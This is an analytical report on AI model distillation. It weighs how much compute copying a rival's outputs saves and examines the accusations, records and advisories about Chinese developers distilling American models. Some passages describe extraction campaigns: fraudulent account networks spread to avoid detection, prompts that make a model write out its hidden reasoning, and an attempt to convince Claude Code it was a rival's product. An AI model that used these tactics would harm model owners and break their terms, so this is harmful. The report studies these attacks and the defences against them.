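Whether distillation reduces the total computing needed for a generally capable model is harder to establish, and researchers' first serious answer was no. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, factual recall and coding, the imitations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, however much imitation data the team added. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise missed the errors.

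Even then, narrow imitation worked far better than broad imitation. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of one benchmark, the student's accuracy on that benchmark rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and much more varied dataset, or a better base model, and that open developers would do best to improve their base models.

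Reasoning traces have since changed part of this picture, because they clearly carry something that answers do not. A weak student may still be unable to use it on hard problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on traces from three commercial models for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The student scored 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone and 52 to 55 percent after training on traces. On the harder MATH problems, traces raised its score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. In *DistillGuard*, training a 7-billion-parameter model on answers with the reasoning stripped out cut its MATH-500 score from 68.4 to 31.4 percent.

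DeepSeek's student models also had much stronger base models and nearly 30 times as much data as the largest imitation set of 2023, with the wrong answers filtered out. This is roughly what Gudibande and colleagues said broad imitation would need. Their finding about factual accuracy has held up better than the claim in their title that imitation is a "false promise". The Shanghai team that imitated o1 in 2024 also saw factual scores slip while planning improved.

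Epoch AI published the most careful overall estimate in April 2026. It asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by training on their models' outputs, and tentatively concluded that distillation probably narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. The estimate rests on three pieces of evidence, none of them strong.

When DeepSeek distilled its own model into Qwen2.5, the gain on MATH was equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by several orders of magnitude, but the gain on GPQA was equivalent to increasing it only several times. A gain that varies this much between tests is a poor measure of general ability, so Epoch looked for cases where a model kept around 95 percent of the original's performance across many kinds of task.

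Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the training compute. But Olmo 3 didn't rely on distillation alone, and better data selection or training methods could account for much of the difference, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. Generating the synthetic data also took millions of GPU-hours, according to Lambert, who worked on the model, and the token count omits them.

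The remaining evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models. Epoch infers from their speed that they have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, and other benchmarks show wider gaps, especially those that depend on recalling facts. Fewer weights also save training compute only if the developer does not offset them by training on more tokens. Finally, OpenAI had access to its teacher's full probabilities, which an outsider would not have.

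Smaller-scale research with better records of the computing used has found similar savings. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) distilled Apertus, an open model with 8 billion weights, into three smaller models, the largest with about 4 billion. They ran 1.7 trillion tokens of text through Apertus once, stored its 256 highest probabilities for every token (about 1.5 petabytes of data) and trained all three students on them.

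| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Average score before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 4B, distilled | 2.0 × 10²², plus 1.4 × 10²² for the teacher's probabilities | 61.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B, trained normally | 9.9 × 10²² | 60.9 |
| Apertus 8B, the teacher | 37 × 10²² | 65.0 |

The student matched a normally trained model of similar size for about a third of the compute, or a fifth if someone else supplies the teacher's output. Part of that saving may come from better text, since Panferov and colleagues used only the highest-quality portion of the teacher's training data. The students inherited the teacher's weaknesses in mathematics and in following instructions.

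### Where the saving runs out

A saving of this kind does not stay the same at every scale. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts the student's loss, L_S, a measure of how badly it predicts real text:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

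L_T is the teacher's loss, N the number of weights in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The square bracket depends on how the teacher's loss compares with L̃_S. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but the terms multiplying the last bracket rise, and past some point the student gets worse, which Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap.

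The teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss, and that simplifies the budget. Ignoring some refinements for small models, the total compute is

6 × N × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T is the teacher's size and D_T the number of tokens in its training data. The terms are the cost of training the student, of running the teacher over the student's text, and of training the teacher. If a developer has to pay all three for the sake of one student, Busbridge and colleagues found that it should skip distillation and train the student normally. Distillation wins when the teacher already exists, and then only up to a certain amount of student compute. Beyond that threshold, which rises with the size of the student, ordinary training does as well or better.

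An outsider copying a rival's model is well placed by this accounting, because the rival has already trained the teacher and runs it on its own chips. But the outsider usually gets text rather than the probabilities that the formula assumes, and ordinary training eventually catches up with distillation. It is uncertain how far these results apply to frontier models. The experiments used English web text and measured predictive loss, whereas a copier mostly wants reasoning and coding skill, and the largest model tested was a small fraction of the size of a current leading model.

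Taken together, I would put the plausible saving on broad ability at around three to sixfold, with much larger savings on narrow skills.

If distillation cut the computing needed for a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP to a fifth, the developer would still need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used.

### Can distillation replace frontier training?

CNAS argues that estimates for a single model miss the main effect, which is that the gains compound. Better fine-tuning makes reinforcement learning more productive, and the developer can then use the improved model's output in the next round of pre-training, which raises the starting point for later stages. A developer that uses American models' output at each stage therefore improves faster than it could alone.

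CNAS bases its view that this happens mainly on how companies behave. Capable companies in a fiercely competitive market have put effort into large distillation campaigns, and CNAS thinks this would be a remarkable mistake if the campaigns were not worthwhile. It also cites Chinese researchers who describe their industry as reliant on shortcuts, and notes that China's industry for expert-written training data is small, which suggests that developers get such data elsewhere.

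How much the behaviour proves depends on what the campaigns cost. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. API prices differ between models and between input and output tokens, so the cost estimate below uses two assumed rates.

| Assumed price per million tokens | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
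|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.75 million | $2 million |
| $25 | $3.75 million | $10 million |

Even the highest figure is small next to the $141 million that MiniMax, the heaviest user of the three, spent on research and training compute in a year. A company would sensibly spend a few million dollars on a modest improvement, so its willingness to pay shows that distillation is useful but is little evidence that it is essential. The low price also counts against the view that distillation hardly matters, since the sum is a bargain for data that can visibly improve a model's post-training.

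Lambert thinks this quantity could do that. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and he considers a tenfold increase quite reasonable. CNAS adds that the total would be far larger than R1's fine-tuning data even if the three companies had split it. The split was uneven, however, and Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At Lambert's rates of tokens per exchange, that is 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than DeepSeek generated for R1 with its own models.

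Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' post-training, because so much reinforcement learning has to follow the first fine-tuning. In his later essay, he also argues that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too soon after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for distillation from it to have influenced them much.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and expects that cutting Chinese developers off from American models would not hamper them much. He thinks the biggest advances come from reinforcement learning, where the usual difficulty is getting varied training tasks, reliable grading and sound engineering. A teacher model's answers do not remove that difficulty. He also notes that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write out their reasoning. In his view, China has plenty of such experts, but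 its developers copy from models because it is cheaper and less trouble. On that view, China's small data industry could grow if developers could no longer get answers from American models.

His best evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, nearly as high as R1's. V3's pre-training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so the base could not have learned o1's reasoning from the web, though it may well have learned from older models' text. To guard against contamination from o1, DeepSeek also repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

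In a later and larger example, Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without distilling from any other company's models, though Microsoft did distill from specialist versions of its own model. It reports scores of 97.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test. The model uses 35 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 33.55 trillion tokens for pre-training and mid-training. Together, these figures imply about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, roughly twice as much as V3.

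This shows that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without a rival's answers, but not how much computing those answers would have saved. Microsoft has money, chips and access to licensed data that most outsiders lack. It also compares the model with others of similar size, not with frontier models. Millidge himself doubts that the company removed every reasoning trace from its data, since such traces are now all over the internet.

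The compounding argument also assumes that distillation's saving grows from one model generation to the next. Suppose distillation cuts the compute needed to match any given frontier model by a factor of five. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the copier's compute must grow just as fast, and the saving stays worth about one year of growth. The loop that CNAS describes could in principle increase the saving with each generation, but the leading developers run the same loop on their own models, with more compute and without waiting for a release. After its own experiments, DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation is economical and effective but that going beyond the present limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

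For an outsider with little compute, distillation is better understood as a way to reduce the computing needed for post-training than as a replacement for the whole project. The two sides mainly disagree about the size of that reduction.

### The experiment nobody has run

Measuring the savings directly would require training the same model twice, with and without a rival's outputs, and comparing the results. According to CNAS, outside analysts cannot do this for the disputed Chinese models because they lack the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is scattered across several American companies' records. Full training runs at the frontier would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The Chinese developers have their own base models and training data, but they have little reason to publish a result that could support the accusations against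 them.

Comparing finished models does not show how much computing distillation saves. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closest to American ones on science, mathematics and software tests and lag on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce that pattern if technical skills are easier to extract, but so would a decision to devote scarce compute to the skills customers pay for.

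DeepSeek ran one smaller version of the test while developing V3, fine-tuning its older V2.5 model with and without reasoning data from an R1-series model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the distilled data raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 percent and the LiveCodeBench score from 31.1 to 37.4, while doubling the average length of answers to the mathematics problems. The design is sound, although the teacher was DeepSeek's own model and the test covered only mathematics and code.

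A developer could repeat this comparison today at an affordable cost. Most distilled data enters after the bulk of pre-training, so both versions could start from one base model, and only the later stages would need to run twice. The comparison would show how much a rival's answers add to a single model, including whether reinforcement learning erases the early advantage. It would not settle CNAS's larger claim that the gains compound. Testing that would require training both versions through several generations, with each new model helping to train the next, while the frontier models being copied keep improving.

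## The accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

American companies and officials have accused at least six Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation. The charge combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that a developer took a model's outputs against the owner's rules, that it trained its own model on them, and that they account for much of that model's quality. Account records can establish that a company took outputs, but they don't by themselves prove that it trained on them, because people also query rival models to test them or to write ordinary software. Even a developer that trains on a rival's outputs may gain little from them.

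Distillation is not illegal in itself, so the rules at issue are mostly terms of service. According to the Reuters review on AsiaOne, OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic does not allow it without permission. Both companies also decline to serve users in China, so a Chinese developer that reaches their models through a false account breaks the rules even if it never trains a model on the output.

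### R1 and the first accusation

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model, and American technology shares fell sharply a week after the release. If DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI, the model's performance and low training cost would look less impressive.

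Within days, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models but gave no details, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. He also predicted that American companies would spend the next few months trying to prevent distillation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of Knowledge Distillation*.

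OpenAI was more guarded, telling the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek. It told other reporters that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had seen people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and that the two companies were investigating.

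If Microsoft's observation is correct, it is evidence that DeepSeek took outputs. The timing also fits, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. But neither company published the account records, the prompts or the number of tokens, so outsiders could not tell whether the data was suitable for training, let alone whether DeepSeek had trained on it.

It is also unclear what DeepSeek could have copied. R1 stood out for its reasoning, but o1 hid its reasoning from users. R1 shows every step, as the DeepLearning.AI article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out. In late 2024 an OpenAI customer could collect o1's final answers and ask the model to reconstruct the steps behind them, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong team did with o1-mini. Final answers are useful for marking a student model's attempts in reinforcement learning, but they contain little of the reasoning that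 produced them.

To train R1 directly on o1's hidden reasoning, DeepSeek would have had to extract that reasoning on a large scale, and nobody has published evidence that it did. DeepSeek's data more plausibly included text from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which had no hidden reasoning. But R1 was far better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics, so it is very unlikely to have learned that skill by imitating GPT-4o.

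### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Part of the reply is in the correspondence with the referees, where DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's reprint of Nature's news report.

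The other part concerns the base model and appears in an appendix to the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek says there that it trained V3's base only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It concedes that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. It adds that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the cooldown, the final stage of pre-training, where developers usually concentrate their best data.

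Those sentences cover only pre-training. For R1's reasoning, DeepSeek describes a process that needs no outside teacher. The company collected several thousand problems and had R1-Zero, the version trained purely by reinforcement learning, attempt each one several times. DeepSeek kept the attempts that were readable and reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek used V3 to tidy the formatting and fix passages that mixed Chinese and English. This small set gave R1 its starting point for further reinforcement learning.

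Neither statement covers the data for R1's other skills, such as writing and answering factual questions. DeepSeek trained these skills with examples reused from V3's fine-tuning. DeepSeek's report on V3 says that an earlier DeepSeek model, V2.5, generated those answers and human annotators checked them, so whether they derive from OpenAI's models depends on what V2.5 was trained on. If DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's answers in 2024, they most likely reached R1 through this data, and they would have affected the style of R1's answers more than its mathematical ability.

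Outsiders cannot check any of this because DeepSeek has not published its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on what they disclose, gives the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquires data.

Researchers who commented on the Nature paper mostly accepted the denial. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he said other laboratories had reproduced enough of the method to suggest that DeepSeek did not need them. That is a good argument against the claim that o1's outputs explain R1's quality, but it does not show whether DeepSeek collected such outputs.

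### What the American companies found in their records

In February 2026 three American companies published more specific accusations. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Google's threat-intelligence team reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In the largest case it described, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Google did not attribute the attempts to a Chinese developer, so its report shows that such extraction happens but adds little to the case against any of the accused companies.

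The most detailed disclosure is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What tied the traffic to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a rubric, politically safe answers | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
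| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It based them partly on correlations between internet addresses and, in some cases, on other companies having seen the same actors on their platforms.

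Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these developers and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. It did not publish the underlying records. Its claims are still much easier to test than those of January 2025, because it named companies, gave quantities and specified how investigators identified the people involved. A false claim to have traced accounts to particular researchers would be risky, since those researchers could contradict it.

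The estimated size of each campaign is the weak point. Many of the accounts belonged to commercial resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic had to separate the two by looking for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, so the totals could include some ordinary use and miss some distillation. Such errors could change a campaign's estimated size considerably without changing the conclusion that it took place.

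DeepSeek, the most famous of the accused, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. MiniMax had nearly ninety times as many. These figures fit poorly with the common view of DeepSeek as the leading copier, though they cover only Claude, and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, on what they called industrial-scale distillation campaigns. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes a passage in which the agencies wrote that the Chinese companies had violated the American companies' terms of use by sending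 requests through several kinds of intermediary.

The agencies listed the models each company had targeted. The table below draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The number of models listed for Moonshot comes from CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | American models it targeted | Purpose, according to the agencies |
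|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; several GPT-4 variants; GPT-5; Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 (GPT-4o) and Kimi K3 (Fable 5) |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Improving Qwen at customer service and agentic work |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini | Training M2 |
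| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5; several GPT-5 variants | Improving Step 4 at coding and agentic work |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

GPT-5 and every Claude, Gemini and Grok model in DeepSeek's row came out after R1, so none of them can have contributed to the V3 of December 2024 or the R1 of January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek released an update of R1 and several updates of V3 later in 2025. Of the models listed, only GPT-4 variants were available early enough to help train the originals. The list does not include o1, the model at the centre of the first accusation. DeepSeek's denial about the original R1 and the agencies' account of its later conduct can therefore both be true.

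Accusations from three security agencies carry more weight than those from a single competitor, but part of the agencies' account seems to repeat Anthropic's. Both accounts describe MiniMax switching to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek prompting a model to narrate the reasoning behind a finished answer. Those details should count only once. The advisory adds most about StepFun, Z.ai and Alibaba, which Anthropic's February announcement did not cover. In the spring, Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign yet against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

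The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented even awareness as an inference and offered no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the companies.

### Evidence that the outputs went into training

The prompts are the best evidence in the American records that the accused developers trained on what they collected. DeepSeek repeatedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it already had. Such text is mainly useful as training data, and a company that only wanted to compare Claude with its own model would have no obvious reason to request it. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which is the job of a reward model in reinforcement learning. It asked for inoffensive versions of questions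 about dissidents and party leaders as well, and Anthropic thinks it wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

The link to a particular model is closer in MiniMax's case. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could then compare the traffic with the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it. A company collecting the best available training data would have reason to do this, as would one whose engineers wanted the best coding assistant, but the repetitive prompts make the second explanation less likely.

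Chinese researchers themselves have supplied some of the firmest evidence. The Reuters review covered more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Besides the papers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and Meituan described earlier, Reuters found that companies had written software to automate distillation and that specialist workers were preparing training material for smaller domestic models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, keep the answer if it is useful, and train on it repeatedly.

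An earlier Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), examined more than 80 papers and patents. It found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic defence systems.

In these documents, Chinese researchers describe training models on the outputs of American models, which leaves little doubt that they do it. The documents are less informative about the companies' flagship products, because the published projects mostly concern small models or single skills. A paper that names GPT-4o as the teacher model also does not show whether the team got access legitimately. A job advertisement that mentions distillation is weaker evidence still, because Chinese developers also distil from their own models.

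### Signs in the models themselves

People have also looked for evidence in the models' behaviour. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT, according to the TechCrunch article *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024). In the OpenAI forum thread *Looks like Deep Seek R1/V3 was distilled from GPT-4/3.5*, a user reported that R1 claimed to come from OpenAI when asked in German which model it was.

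A language model has no record of who made it. When a user asks its name, it produces a likely continuation of the conversation, and on the web AI assistants have usually answered that question by saying they are ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. Developers normally correct this with training examples or a hidden instruction that states the model's identity. In the forum exchange, R1's visible reasoning began with a statement that it had no context for the question, so its answer appears to have been a guess.

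Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was not satisfied with this explanation. She told TechCrunch that a model accidentally trained on ChatGPT's text would not necessarily produce output resembling OpenAI's customised messages. Her point about distinctive phrasing is fair, but a model identifying itself as ChatGPT is weak evidence of distillation. Google's Gemini, when prompted in Mandarin, has identified itself as a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, and few people conclude that Google distilled Baidu's model.

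When a model calls itself ChatGPT, the strength of this as evidence of distillation depends on how much more common the mistake is in distilled models than in others. Suppose that 60 percent of distilled models sometimes make it and 30 percent of other models do. Seeing the mistake would then raise the odds of distillation from even to two to one. Nobody has measured the real rates. A model calling itself Claude would probably be stronger evidence, because the web contains far more text about ChatGPT, but its strength would depend on the same comparison.

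A model that never identifies itself by its teacher's name may still have been trained on the teacher's answers, because a careful copier can remove the name from the data with a simple search. According to the advisory, MiniMax tried to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that Claude Code was a MiniMax product. The agencies classed this as an attack on the tool. One plausible purpose would be to collect answers that already carried MiniMax's name.

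Statistical tests look for subtler traces. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on than to similar text it has not seen. Some text is simply easy to predict, however, so a tester also needs a reference model that cannot have trained on the suspected teacher. In its simplest form, the score for a possible teacher T is

score(T) = average of [log p(x) − log r(x)] over texts x written by T

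where p(x) is the probability that the suspect model gives to a text and r(x) is the probability that the reference gives it. A high score means that the suspect finds T's writing unusually predictable. The tester computes the score for several possible teachers and ranks them.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) applies a test of this kind to R1, using DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller DeepSeek model, as the reference. Two models ranked near the top as possible teachers: o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model that Alibaba released in November 2024. The researchers say this raises the possibility that one of them influenced R1, and the result supports little more than that.

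R1 could have got that score in several ways without DeepSeek querying o1. Answers from o1 were on the web, and DeepSeek admits that its crawl contained OpenAI's output. QwQ may have learned from o1, in which case anything DeepSeek took from QwQ would carry the same traces. Any strong reasoning model might also predict another's solutions better than a small model from before the reasoning era would, even if neither had learned from the other.

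Indirect traces were also a problem when the researchers tested GPT-OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI. The results suggested influence from the same group of o1, R1 and QwQ, but they were hard to interpret because R1 and QwQ might have got their own traces from o1. The researchers also had no older model from the same family to use as a reference, so they used GPT-2 instead for the larger of the two. Tests like these can show that two models are related, but they are much worse at showing who copied from whom or whether the copying broke any rules.

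A watermark, a statistical pattern that the owner builds into a model's text, would be harder to explain as coincidence. But watermarked answers can also end up on web pages, so even a clear match would not by itself show whether a developer ran a distillation campaign or picked up the answers in an ordinary web crawl. To distinguish the two, the owner would need a mark tied to particular accounts.

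### Do the outputs explain the models' quality?

The American agencies made the strongest claim. They wrote that the Chinese developers' distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", as quoted by CyberScoop. Anthropic had already argued that the developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

The agencies counted billions of tokens. That is a substantial amount for fine-tuning, comparable with what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, but tiny beside the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. The quantities therefore support the narrower claim that outputs from American models could be the core of a company's post-training data, though not of everything it does. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the six companies, each spent well over $100 million on research and training compute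 in a year, which they would hardly have done if copying had replaced that work.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million training cost of V3, misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The figure covers only the final training run, so it does leave out data, but the copied data probably cost little. At the token counts and prices assumed in the previous section, the Claude exchanges that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek would have cost less than $100,000. The agencies may instead mean what American companies spent to make such answers possible, which is a complaint about fairness more than a correction to DeepSeek's accounts. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no independent cost estimate.

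The agencies accuse Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the same accusation in the summer. Lambert thinks K3 came out too soon after Fable 5 for distillation to have shaped it much. If both are right, Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs, but K3 would have been nearly as good without them.

Chinese officials have publicly rejected the accusations. In April 2026 the embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

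In July China's commerce ministry had in turn accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This may well be true, but the two cases differ where the Chinese models are open. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, so an American company that trains on R1's answers is not breaking DeepSeek's rules.

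Chinese officials took a different line in private talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July 2026. US officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of outputs from American models could amount to theft of intellectual property, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against conduct that did amount to such theft, but made no concrete commitments. This position does not require denying that the copying happened. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to copy American models.

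The US government believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, the same official told Reuters. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have reasons to prefer their own version. An American official can use distillation to explain how China kept up despite the chip controls, while people close to Chinese companies would naturally prefer to credit the companies' engineers.

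The public evidence cannot establish whether distillation was the main reason for the Chinese models' performance, because that depends on how good they would have been without the American models' answers. The claim is least plausible for DeepSeek in early 2025, when R1-Zero had learned to reason without worked examples to imitate and o1's hidden reasoning traces were hard to get. It is more plausible for MiniMax's coding models in 2026, since MiniMax collected millions of Claude's answers on the skills it was trying to sell. The records show what MiniMax took and strongly suggest that it trained on the material, but they do not show how much worse its model would otherwise have been.

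## What companies and governments do to stop distillation

The owner of a model can choose who uses it, change what its answers contain, or keep it off the market. Governments can try to punish anyone who copies it anyway. All of these measures also affect honest customers, because copiers want the same answers that customers pay for.

### Controlling access

To enforce their bans on users in China, OpenAI and Anthropic can check where a request comes from, who pays for it and, for larger customers, which company is behind the account. These checks block people who apply under their own names, but not resellers whose accounts are registered outside China, so companies also monitor how accounts behave.

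Watching accounts one at a time catches only careless copiers, such as those who request millions of answers from a single account within weeks. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that a campaign can use hundreds of accounts that each look normal. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding assistant might easily generate in a month. Investigators therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods.

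Each company sees only part of this evidence. A reseller knows its customers, but the model's owner sees only the reseller's accounts, where requests from many customers are mixed together. When a company sells its model through a cloud platform, the platform keeps the billing records and the owner may never see the prompts. If a copier uses several companies' models, each company sees only a fraction of the copier's traffic.

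Companies pool warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. A member can easily share a suspicious payment method or internet address, and the others can search their own records for it. This sharing does not cover resellers and smaller providers outside the Forum.

Account checks don't stop legitimate customers from selling the answers they collect. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers direct distillation campaigns fairly simple to stop and purchases of other people's conversations much harder. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

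Companies also have a financial reason to tolerate distillation, since copiers pay for the tokens they use. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's defences, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt, and says it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. At $5 to $25 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $5 million to $25 million. Anthropic can afford to lose that, but a smaller provider might be more reluctant to ban paying customers.

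### Hiding the reasoning

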